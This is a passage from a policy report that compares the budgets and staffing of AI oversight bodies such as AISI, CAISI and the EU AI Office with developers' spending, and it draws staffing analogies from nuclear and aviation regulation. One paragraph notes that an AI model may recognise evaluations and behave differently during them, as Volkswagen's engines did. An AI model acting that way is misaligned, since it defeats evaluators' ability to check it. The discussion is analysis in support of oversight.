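These choices also affect comparisons between governments. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while FAS put it at roughly one-tenth. At October's exchange rate, it is about one-ninth of AISI's £66 million. The share would be one-sixth using IFP's figure of $15 million, and more than three-fifths using all $55 million of NIST's AI money. AISI's October increase would lower the share for CAISI's $10 million to 1/13 if the new money lasts four years, or 1/25 if it lasts one.

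IFP also calculated that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if it got the same share of US public spending as AISI gets of Britain's. This looks too high. Britain's public spending is around £1.3 trillion and US federal spending is around $7 trillion, so AISI's £66 million scales up to about $350 million. IFP may have used a larger budget for AISI or a narrower definition of government spending.

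### Four figures for the developer

Developers' finances are harder to establish because OpenAI and Anthropic have been private companies for most of their existence and Google does not report its frontier AI work separately. The figures for OpenAI below come from its own statements, press reports and outside estimates, and cover different periods.

Revenue is the easiest figure to find. When OpenAI announced a funding round in March 2026, it put its revenue at $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Revenue can understate OpenAI's spending, because the company also spends investors' money. In the first half of 2025 it spent $6.7 billion on research and development and had revenue of $4.3 billion, according to The Information. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, about 4,500 times AISI's budget, but that figure overstates its spending on AI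 because most of the money came from advertising.

Research spending is closer to the work an evaluator has to understand. Doubling OpenAI's figure for the first half of 2025 gives $13.4 billion a year. This is probably well below what the company spends now, but it includes research on products that pose little danger.

Computing costs show how large an experiment a company can run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, some $5 billion of it on research and most of the rest on running models for users. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030, an average of $120 billion a year if the total covers five years. Research spending already includes research computing, so adding computing spending to it would count billions of dollars twice. Companies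 that buy chips also report the cost differently from those that rent them, so a rise in computing costs may partly reflect a switch between renting and buying.

Developers' spending on safety and evaluation most closely matches the work of AISI and CAISI, but no frontier developer appears to publish that figure. Even an insider would struggle to calculate it, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes the product easier to sell, and a security team protects trade secrets as well as the public. One of the few public commitments was OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported the following year that the company had not kept the promise.

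The table therefore makes the safety comparison twice, assuming that safety accounts for 1% and then 5% of research spending. Each ratio is the number of OpenAI dollars for every public dollar.

| OpenAI figure | Dollars a year | Per AISI dollar ($89 million) | Per CAISI dollar ($10 million) | Per dollar of NIST AI work ($55 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, March 2026 rate | 24 billion | 270 | 2,400 | 440 |
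| Research, 2025 rate | 13.4 billion | 150 | 1,340 | 240 |
| Computing, 2024 estimate | 7 billion | 79 | 700 | 130 |
| Computing, planned average to 2030 | 120 billion | 1,350 | 12,000 | 2,200 |
| Safety, if 5% of research | 670 million | 7.5 | 67 | 12 |
| Safety, if 1% of research | 134 million | 1.5 | 13 | 2.4 |

OpenAI's advantage over the American government ranges from 2.4-fold to 12,000-fold, depending on which figures are compared. The choice of figure for OpenAI can change the result by a factor of about 900, whereas using $55 million instead of $10 million for CAISI's budget changes it by a factor of only 5.5. An advocate for more funding will tend to compare CAISI's appropriation with OpenAI's revenue or planned spending on computing, while someone who thinks the gap is exaggerated can compare funding for all of NIST's AI work with OpenAI's safety spending.

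The safety rows are the most relevant to oversight but also the least certain. On these figures, AISI spends more on safety than OpenAI does if OpenAI devotes less than about 0.7% of its research spending to safety. Requiring developers to publish this percentage, using a common definition, would improve the comparison more than better estimates of their revenue would. AISI also has to divide its money among several developers, so even if its budget equalled one developer's safety spending, it would have less to spend on that developer than the developer itself spends on safety.

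### The £10 million for British regulators

In February 2024, the British government announced £10 million to help existing regulators, such as those for communications and competition, prepare for AI. In May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged this clearly insufficient in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), particularly when compared with even the British revenues of leading AI developers. The committee asked the government to agree with regulators on more support, in proportion to the task, and suggested that it consider a levy on the industry. Regulators of medicines and banks already raise much of their income from the companies they supervise.

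The committee was probably right that £10 million was too little, but regulators' staffing needs support that conclusion better than developers' revenues do. Divided equally among a dozen regulators, £10 million comes to about £830,000 each, enough to employ a few specialists for a year or so. A regulator with a serious AI caseload would need more than that, and the number of specialists it needs doesn't depend on how much developers such as OpenAI earn in Britain.

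In January 2025, the next government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, in which the investor Matt Clifford recommended funding regulators to expand their AI capabilities and called some of the needs urgent. The £120 million announced in October 2026, however, is for AISI, which has no power to regulate. A total for British "AI oversight" would therefore show a large increase even if the regulators the committee was worried about had received nothing more.

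### AI agents as a replacement for staff

AI agents now write most of the leading developers' code and do a growing share of their research. This makes headcount a weaker measure of either side's capacity, because an engineer who directs fifty agents can do far more than one who works alone. Budgets still reflect this difference, but only if they include spending on computing.

If an agency has 100 engineers and a developer has 1,000, the developer is ten times larger by headcount. If AI agents add the equivalent of one extra worker for each of the agency's engineers and nine for each of the developer's, the agency has the output of 200 people and the developer that of 10,000. The developer's output is then 50 times the agency's, with no change in headcount. Researchers do not have reliable estimates of how much agents increase output on either side, and the increase would differ by task.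 Agents probably help more with running a thousand tests than with deciding whether a company's risk report is convincing.

Epoch AI (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimated that the supply of this labour, measured as the capacity of all AI chips sold to date to run agents, rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The increase came largely from newer chips that run agents more efficiently, and Epoch expects growth to slow. The estimate covers the whole world, so it cannot show how many agents OpenAI or AISI runs, but it suggests that a comparison of staff numbers can go out of date within months.

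An agency with a flat computing budget may fall behind by less than a factor of 4.6 if it rents newer chips, because it benefits from the same efficiency gains as developers. It still falls behind to the extent that developers increase their spending. An agency that bought its own machines two years ago is worse off, since its hardware has not improved.

Public bodies still budget mainly for people. IFP's model of a better-funded CAISI sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, which may be too low for testing agents. At a hypothetical $50 per attempt, an evaluation with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost $250,000 for one model. Forty such evaluations would use up CAISI's entire 2026 appropriation, leaving nothing for staff. Because costs multiply this way, evaluators run fewer attempts or shorter tasks when money is tight, and so may miss a dangerous ability that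 appears only once in a hundred tries.

AISI has more computing power than its budget suggests, because the £66 million doesn't include its priority access to public supercomputers. A developer's accounts would include the cost of similar machines, often as its largest expense. The spending ratio therefore overstates AISI's disadvantage by an unknown amount. Readers could correct for this if AISI published how much computing time it used each year.

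Access to the strongest models matters as much as the money to run them. Developers can use a model internally for months before its release, while government staff may have to work with weaker ones. IFP notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American critical infrastructure, still could not use Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after the company released it. AISI's 17-day loss of early access to American models would not have appeared in any budget either. One could measure this part of the gap by counting the days between when a developer's own researchers start using a model and when an evaluator's staff can use it.

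The best agents usually come from the companies an evaluator is checking, and an agent might be a poor judge of a model trained in the same way, or share its blind spots. An agency can reduce this risk by using agents from several developers and having people check a sample of the results, but both measures cost money and the checks also need staff.

### What a spending ratio can show

A spending ratio is most useful for judging whether a public body can compete for things that both sides buy, most clearly skilled people. IFP puts the full cost of one CAISI technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 of them if it spent nothing on computing. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. At $1 million each, the same appropriation would pay for ten people.

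Lower public pay also means the ratio overstates the difference in staff. OpenAI's revenue is 270 times AISI's budget, but its March headcount was only 18 times as large as AISI's. Some people accept less money to work for a government, and AISI can pay more than most of the British civil service. A larger budget may not help an agency that is not allowed to recruit or whose pay scales stop it from matching an offer. The House bill on CAISI, for example, caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap, but withdrew that one too.

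Changes in the ratio over time can be more informative than its level if the definitions stay the same. If a developer's computing costs triple in two years while an evaluator's computing budget stays flat, the evaluator will probably be able to examine a smaller share of what the developer builds. The ratio of 12,000 to one alone does not show this, because evaluating a model costs far less than training it and no agency needs to match a developer's spending.

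The ratio also doesn't show whether the agency has spent its money well or has enough of it. When he withdrew his $100 million amendment, Obernolte admitted that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required" for CAISI to do its job. He could not have worked out the amount from OpenAI's accounts, because the company's revenue can double without adding to CAISI's duties.

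## How much capacity is enough

Obernolte could not say how much CAISI's job would cost, partly because nobody has agreed on what "enough" capacity means. An oversight body could try to match the capacity of entire AI developers, their safety teams, the best independent evaluators or other governments, or it could aim to have enough people for its own duties. Depending on the target, CAISI would need between a few dozen and several thousand people.

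### Five yardsticks

The argument for matching a developer's whole workforce is that a company with thousands of engineers can meet any question with a technical answer that a small agency cannot assess, and can hire away the agency's best people. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for senior technical staff and found $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI, and $241,000 to $422,000 at the European offices of leading AI companies. The AI Office's highest rate is below AISI's lowest, so its pay is low even compared with another public body. Narrowing the pay gap makes more sense than matching developers' headcount. Many of a developer's employees sell or run products, which no regulator does, and a government that wanted parity would have to hire thousands more people whenever OpenAI expanded.

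A developer's safety team is a closer comparison for a government evaluator. A government team of the same size could plausibly repeat the developer's main tests and notice what was missing. But the developer decides how large its safety team is, and halving it would shrink the measured gap without making the public safer. The departures that Kokotajlo described at OpenAI, for example, would narrow the gap even if government capacity stayed the same.

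Independent evaluators avoid this problem because the companies do not control their size. METR tests frontier models almost entirely for what they can do as agents, and Gardhouse and colleagues put its staff at 30. They argue that if one kind of risk takes that many people, the AI Office will struggle to cover every kind. The Office's safety unit is already slightly larger than METR, but it must also handle biological weapons, manipulation and enforcement. METR can choose which models to examine and how deeply, while a regulator is responsible for every model the law covers and may have to defend its findings in court. METR's size is therefore more useful as a minimum for one risk area than as a target for a whole regulator.

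Comparisons with other governments are realistic, because another country has already found the money and the people. They also require a decision about whether to scale for a country's size. IFP's figure of $850 million for CAISI scales AISI's budget by total public spending, and it looks too high even by that method. But testing a model takes as many people in a small country as in a large one, so there is little reason to scale. Without scaling, matching AISI would cost about $89 million a year. The main objection to these comparisons is that every government may have too little capacity, so matching the best of them might still not be enough.

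The remaining yardstick is sufficiency, or whether a body has enough people and money for its own duties. It is the only one an agency could use to decide what to hire for. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would write this test into law by requiring CAISI's director to report each year on "any talent or personnel gaps" that affect the center's work. The test's weakness is that somebody has to decide what the duties are and how thoroughly to perform them. A legislature can close the gap on paper by deleting duties, and an agency that wants a larger budget can define its duties broadly.

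Sufficiency is still the best of the five for setting a budget, and the others are useful checks on it. How far sufficient capacity falls below parity with developers depends on how much cheaper it is to check an AI model than to build one.

### Whether checking costs less than building

In many industries, checking costs far less than building. Companies have to keep records, for example, so a tax inspector can pick some entries and ask for the receipts instead of redoing the accounts.

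Sampling can save a great deal of work. Suppose a developer submits 10,000 test results, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the regulator reruns *n* tests chosen at random. The chance that the regulator finds at least one error is about

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 5% of the results are wrong, 60 reruns give a 95% chance of finding an error. The regulator would need 60 reruns even if the developer had submitted 100,000 results, so its workload does not grow with the developer's. But sampling is bad at finding rare errors. At an error rate of 1%, the regulator needs about 300 reruns. If only one result in 10,000 is wrong, it would have to rerun 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

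Several laws already make developers supply the evidence. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models by the time they put it on the market, including their evaluation results and the safeguards they adopted. The Office can then spend its time reading and challenging these reports.

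The tax analogy fails if nobody yet knows how to test AI models reliably. Accountants follow agreed rules, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, and published results often leave out how uncertain they are. The European code also lets companies choose evaluation methods they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art", so officials need to know the state of the art to dispute a company's choice.

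Even an existing test can take a lot of work to run well. IFP points out that a model's performance depends increasingly on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. To find the most a model can do, evaluators have to try many setups, then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see, for example, whether it failed because the question was faulty.

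Rerunning a developer's tests is also of little use if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Car regulators met this problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, so repeating the tests produced the same low readings. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. An AI evaluator who suspects something similar has to design tests that the model cannot distinguish from normal use, or study records of normal use. Both take more skill and access than repeating a test.

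Developers can also withhold information. If a company leaves its 100 worst results out of the file, the regulator will never find them by sampling it. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that American evaluators currently get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The U.S. House of Representatives draft would do little to change this, and it would bar governments from using information that companies share with CAISI to regulate the activity concerned. A regulator in this position would gain more from a legal right to see the full test logs than from ten more engineers.

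Checking a frontier model is much cheaper than training one, which can cost billions of dollars. But a regulator has to develop many of its own tests, so it should expect its costs to be closer to a research group's than a tax office's.

### Staff for a year of releases

Once an agency has decided how thoroughly to check each model, it can estimate its staffing from the workload, as drug regulators do. If developers release *R* models a year, the agency tests each in *A* risk areas, each test takes *w* person-weeks, and one full-time employee works *H* weeks a year, the agency needs

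FTE = (*R* × *A* × *w*) / *H*

For example, an agency that tests 12 releases a year in four risk areas, with six person-weeks for each test, would need 288 person-weeks a year. At 44 working weeks per person, that is about 6.5 full-time equivalent staff. If the number of releases doubled, the agency would need about 13, or it would have to cut each test to three person-weeks.

A broader definition of a release could increase CAISI's testing workload. The U.S. House of Representatives draft would require developers to report on new models and any "substantial modification", such as a new feature that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. If every model had one such change a year and CAISI tested each change, its workload would double even if companies trained no extra models.

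Deadlines matter even more. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that companies submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Each model in the example takes 24 person-weeks, so reviewing one in four weeks takes six people. If three companies submit models in the same month, the team needs 18 people, nearly three times the yearly average. Developers often release models within weeks of each other, so a regulator that hires for the average will regularly run out of time.

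The law has to settle what happens when the regulator can't finish its tests in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assessed a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to test models before release, but developers could release them anyway if it missed the deadline. The requirement then binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". With 6.5 people to test three models, CAISI would finish about a third of its tests, and the companies could release all three models.

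The formula leaves out inventing new tests, reviewing risk reports, investigating incidents, and management. The 6.5 FTE is therefore the staff needed to run known tests on a steady flow of models, not an estimate for a whole agency.

### How much checking deters violations

A regulator that can impose penalties does not have to catch every violation. It has to make breaking the rules a bad bet, a logic that the economist Gary Becker formalised in 1968. If *p* is the probability that the regulator detects and punishes a violation, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what the company gains by breaking the rule, the regulator deters a company that cares only about money when

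*p* × *F* > *g*

AI Act fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $720 million for a company with OpenAI's revenue in March 2026. Suppose such a company could gain $200 million by skipping a required evaluation and releasing a model a month early. The expected fine would exceed that gain only if the probability of receiving the maximum fine were above 200/720, or about 28%.

The number of staff this takes depends on how often an inspection uncovers a violation. If it does so half the time, the regulator has to inspect at least 56% of releases, or seven of the 12 in the earlier example. That takes 168 person-weeks, or less than four FTE. But if an inspection uncovers a violation only a quarter of the time, the company can still expect to gain from violating even if the regulator inspects all 12 releases. The regulator would then need better inspectors, more access or larger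 penalties.

If the company gains more than $720 million, a fine alone cannot deter it, even if detection is certain. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market helps, since losing European sales could cost more than the fine. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a similar combination in a proposed American bill, the SAFE AI Act, which includes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. AISI and CAISI cannot fine anyone, so for them *F* is only the embarrassment of a bad report, and CAISI has stopped publishing reports.

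The condition also assumes that the developer knows it is breaking the rule. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will not respond to the threat of a fine, and only testing the model can reveal the mistake. For the most serious risks, a regulator should therefore test every relevant model, even if inspecting half of them would deter deliberate violations.

### IFP's estimate for CAISI

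The most detailed public estimate of what an AI oversight body needs is IFP's 2026 costing of CAISI. IFP estimated that a limited version of the center would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. It took the tasks given to CAISI by the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and a Commerce Department announcement, sorted them into four groups, and estimated the staff needed for each after speaking to people at leading evaluation organisations.

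IFP allows $350,000 for each technical employee. It started from a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest ordinary federal pay grade in Washington, and multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, based on NIST's ratio of operating costs to salaries. Dividing each group's cost by $350,000 gives a rough headcount for the equipped version.

| Group of tasks | Cost a year | Implied staff |
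|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | about 149 |

IFP then added one leader or support worker for every six to ten technical staff, for a total of 163 to 173 people costing $57 million to $61 million. It added 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new sum for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. This brings the total to $74 million to $79 million. The published figure is "up to" $84 million, so IFP presumably allowed for a somewhat larger leadership and support team than its ratio suggests. Working backwards from $84 million gives about 185 people, and the limited version comes to about 57 people.

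The estimate supports the view that checking frontier AI resembles research, since it puts the cost of developing evaluations and standards at almost twice that of running evaluations and monitoring progress. The monitoring group has 39 people, six times the 6.5 in the illustration above, though its duties include studying foreign AI projects and working with intelligence agencies.

Some of the assumptions are easy to vary. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time and keeps the rest of the equipped version as it is.

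| Change | Budget a year |
|---|---|
| None | $84 million |
| AI agents halve the cost of the monitoring group | $75 million |
| No separate 10% for overheads | $76 million |
| Computing at 30% instead of 8% | $100 million |
| Salaries at the middle of METR's range ($270,000) | $116 million |
| Twice as many people developing evaluations and standards | $116 million |

The separate 10% for overheads may count some costs twice, because the multiplier of 1.8 already includes most of NIST's running costs. Correcting the other questionable assumptions would mostly raise the budget. IFP expects evaluations to last "many years" before they need major updates, which would let CAISI move engineers to other work after the first wave. That is hard to believe when the models being tested improve so quickly. If the team has to keep rebuilding its tests, few of those engineers will be free to move. IFP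 also applies one salary to everyone, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

The list of duties matters more than any of these numbers. The Action Plan's tasks are recommendations, and some have little to do with checking what developers claim. The equipped CAISI would help run hackathons, represent American interests in international standards bodies and support a centre where banks and utilities share reports of AI-enabled attacks. Even the limited version would test new American and foreign models for critical risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Much of the difference between $26 million and $84 million therefore pays for a broader mission, though some pays for more frequent and more thorough tests. But IFP costed a body with no legal duty to test every model by a deadline. Such a duty would add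 the peaks in workload described above.

IFP checked its staffing estimate against existing organisations such as AISI, so its method is also not fully independent of the other yardsticks. If those organisations are too small for the job, IFP's cost estimate is probably too low as well. It is best read as the cost of a competent agency of the present kind, give or take perhaps $30 million.

### Other targets and the American bills

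Most other targets are given without a calculation. At a House hearing in July 2026, Obernolte said CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more money, particularly to recruit specialists for "tours of duty" in government. In Europe, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice proposed 100 FTE for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total for work on the AI Act, Gardhouse and colleagues report.

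The table converts dollars into people so that these targets can be compared. It uses $454,000 per person, the cost implied by IFP's model with overheads, contracts and computing included.

| Target | Money a year | People |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, bill approved by the House Science Committee | $20 million | about 44 |
| CAISI, limited version (IFP) | $26 million | about 57 |
| CAISI, equipped version (IFP) | $84 million | about 185 |
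| CAISI, Obernolte | $100 million | about 220 |
| AI Office, safety unit | not stated | 100 |
| AI Office, all AI Act work | not stated | 200 |

The larger American targets and the European total for AI Act work are both around 200 people. This agreement is weaker evidence for that figure than it seems, because the AI Office has to enforce a law, with investigations and fines, while CAISI mostly tests models and writes guidelines. The people who set the targets also knew that AISI has about 250 staff, and may have been guided by what seemed politically possible. Still, the existing teams are well short of every target except the smallest. The AI Office's two enforcement units had 71 people in August 2026, about a third of the 200 proposed.

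Obernolte's June 2026 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but that money would also have to pay for more work than IFP's $84 million. The draft gives CAISI 27 duties, which include watermarking methods, a list of occupations that need AI training and ways for the government to detect fraud. CAISI would also license the private organisations that audit developers, set their conflict-of-interest rules and review their findings. An equal split would give each duty $3.7 million a year, or about eight people.

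The draft addresses some constraints that money alone would not remove. CAISI could hire any number of technical experts and pay them up to the vice president's salary. It could also charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs, and spend the income without waiting for Congress. Unlike a fixed sum, fees would let the budget grow with the workload, but they would also make the agency depend on the companies it checks. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The risk is smaller if the law sets the fees and companies cannot choose their evaluator. The whole section on CAISI would expire after three years, which would make it harder to recruit people who want a career there.

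Congress has since moved on to three stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers they would create. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they would need very different numbers of government staff. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally.

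The announcement of the SAFE AI Act gives no budget, but the cost can be roughly estimated. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier developers. Assigning ten evaluators to each would take 50 people, or about $23 million a year at IFP's cost per person. That figure does not include developing new tests at CAISI. The institute argues that with so few companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch.

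Private auditors would reduce the number of testers the government needs, but the regulator would still need people who could tell a good audit from a bad one. How many it needs depends partly on how many companies are covered. The version of the FRONTIER Act published in July required annual audits only from developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A threshold that high would keep the number of audits small, so a handful of specialists might be enough to review them.

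Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. That is a short time to build up a staff, since the AI Office took about two years to reach the size announced for its first day. But the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately, so for more than a year the Commerce Secretary might have to rely on CAISI's current staff alone to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

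## Staffing ratios in nuclear power and aviation

IFP's cost estimate for CAISI needed an assumption for almost every task. A quicker method is to take an industry that governments have overseen for decades, divide the regulator's staff by the number of things it regulates, and apply that ratio to AI developers. Nuclear power and aviation are obvious candidates because one failure can kill many people and the companies know their products better than the inspectors do. But the two ratios differ widely, because American nuclear inspectors work inside every plant, while aviation inspectors leave much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees.

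### Staff per reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. According to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, its 2026 budget is $971.5 million and pays for 2,802 full-time equivalent staff (FTE). The country has 95 operating reactors, so the NRC has about 29 FTE and $10.2 million per reactor. These figures overstate the oversight each reactor gets, because the NRC also regulates fuel factories, nuclear waste and medical uses of radioactive material, and reviews designs for unbuilt reactors. Its programme for operating reactors has 1,380 FTE and $411.6 million, or about 14.5 FTE and $4.3 million per reactor. Of those 1,380 FTE, 485 work on oversight, or about five per reactor, and the rest work on licensing, research, training and other tasks.

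The NRC also stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, where they watch daily operations and are the first to respond when something goes wrong. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) counts 55 operating plants, so there should be at least 110 resident inspectors. That is about 1.2 per reactor, since a plant can have one, two or three reactors.

Some evidence suggests that inspectors who are regularly present find problems that occasional visits miss. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reviewed ten years of results from the procedure that checks whether plants find and fix their own problems. Inspectors had made 972 findings under it, but only 12 rose above the lowest level of safety significance. None of the 12 came from the team inspection that each plant received every two years. Twelve is a small number,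 and plants may fix problems because they know a team is coming. Still, NRC staff concluded that resident and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their routine work, and proposed ending the regular team visits.

### Inspection hours

Inspection hours measure scrutiny more directly than headcount does. The NRC sets a baseline of inspections that every plant receives, however well it performs. This baseline fell from about 2,165 hours a year per site in 2000 to about 2,018 in 2025, and the staff proposed cutting it by a further 38%, to 1,245. Security inspections would lose 48% of their hours and emergency preparedness inspections 56%. Part of the reduction began in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the NRC told inspectors that year to check the minimum number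 of items under each procedure instead of a number between the minimum and the maximum.

The commissioners approved the changes in March 2026, and the NRC (2026) announcement repeated the 38% figure. But they also decided to hold a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years, although the staff had proposed doing it every year. According to NRC training slides, this cuts about 117 more hours a year. Unless the agency spends those hours on other inspections, the baseline falls to about 1,128 hours, or 44% below the old level.

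These hours can also be used to test the task-based method. At 1,245 hours for each of 55 sites, the baseline takes about 68,500 hours a year. That equals the work of 39 inspectors, each working 44 weeks of 40 hours, or 1,760 hours a year. The NRC has requested 280 FTE for reactor inspection and assessment in 2027, about seven times as many. Direct inspection hours exclude preparation, travel, report writing and training, and the agency also needs staff in reserve for plants that develop problems. An estimate for an AI regulator that counts only the hours spent running tests, such as the 6.5 FTE in the earlier example, could be too low by a similar factor.

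The NRC staff justified the cut with 25 years of data. The yearly number of events that could have led to a damaged reactor core fell by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have run at roughly half the rate of the early 2000s. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 reactors in the top performance category. Inspection hours barely changed while plants became safer, so the data are weaker evidence that plants will stay safe with far fewer hours than that they became safer with steady hours. The staff acknowledged that inspectors might miss some hidden design faults and take longer to notice declining performance.

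It will also be harder to tell whether this happens, because the NRC is raising the threshold for recording a finding. Inspectors will generally document a problem only if it had an actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not work. Recorded findings will probably fall even if the plants do not change. At least one official formally dissented from the new threshold, and the agency has not published the reasons.

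### Fees and departures

In 2026 the NRC expects to collect $818.9 million in fees from companies, or 84% of its budget, leaving taxpayers to cover $152.6 million. It charges companies for the licensing and inspection they receive and spreads most other costs across annual fees. The law requires the agency to recover roughly its whole budget, except for certain activities such as preparing rules for advanced reactors.

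Fees have not protected the NRC's staffing, because Congress and the president still decide how large the agency may be. The NRC has requested 2,606 FTE for 2027, 7% fewer than in 2026, which would lower the ratio to 27 per reactor. Actual staffing is probably lower still. In the 2025 fiscal year, 335 people left and 105 joined, whereas the agency had grown by 68 the year before. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The budget document projected 186 new hires for the 2026 fiscal year, which looks unlikely if only 59 people had joined since early 2025.

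The NRC's list of critical needs includes resident inspectors and senior risk engineers. Its managers report that they often recruit well at entry level, spend heavily on training, and then struggle to keep people as their market value peaks. The Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* reports that an official told a conference the Trump administration expects the agency to grow again as companies apply to build reactors. But new recruits will not immediately replace the senior specialists whose departure Crowell described.

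### Staff per aircraft manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs far more safety staff than the NRC but has far more to oversee. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* lists 7,477 aviation safety employees in January 2026 and 1,312 approved manufacturers, or 5.7 employees per manufacturer. Most of those employees oversee airlines, repair shops, pilots and mechanics rather than manufacturers.

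A better count for comparison with AI developers includes only the people who check designs and factories. The FAA had 728 safety engineers in 2025, according to Ryan in *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. That is about one for every two manufacturers. The agency also had 251 non-supervisory manufacturing inspectors, or one for every five. The Aircraft Certification Service, which does most of this work for the FAA, has a 2026 budget of $379.2 million, according to a letter to Congress from the aerospace trade group AIA. This comes to $289,000 per manufacturer, about a fifteenth of what the NRC's operating-reactor programme spends per reactor.

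These averages give Boeing and a small maker of seat parts equal weight. Only 57 of the 251 inspectors work on large transport aircraft. Boeing has well over 150,000 employees, so even if all 57 inspected only Boeing, there would be more than 2,600 employees per inspector. The highest ratio in the earlier comparison between OpenAI and the AI Office was 381. Many Boeing employees work on military aircraft or in offices, but the FAA still could not check the company's airliners part by part with 57 inspectors.

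The FAA sets staffing targets by multiplying the average recorded time for each activity by the number of activities it expects. Experts then adjust the result. The method resembles the workload formula for AI evaluations, but it uses actual timesheet data. Its weakness is that past hours reflect past staffing. If short-staffed inspectors rushed a 20-hour audit in 10 hours, later targets would be based on 10 hours.

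### How delegation works

The FAA can manage with so few people because it authorises others to act for it. It has 1,889 individual designees for aircraft certification, and 63 organisations hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for the same work. Under an ODA, a company runs a unit of its own employees who check designs and test results on the FAA's behalf.

A manufacturer that wants approval for a new airliner first proposes how it will show that the design meets each safety rule. FAA engineers decide which of that evidence to review themselves and which to delegate to a unit within the company. The unit examines the delegated drawings, analyses and tests, and approves them if they comply. The FAA supervises the unit, can take work back, and decides whether to certify the aircraft. The company cannot sell the aircraft to airlines without that certification.

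When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated duties. That could be enough under favourable conditions. If *D* delegates work full time, the FAA re-examines a share *a* of their work, and re-examining it takes a fraction *c* of the original effort, the FAA needs

FTE = *D* × *a* × *c*

An office of 45 could re-examine 10% of the work of 1,500 delegates if each review took 30% as long as the original work, but the office also had its own certification work to do. A random check of one item in ten would miss any particular dangerous item 90% of the time, so the method depends on engineers who know which items are dangerous.

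### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

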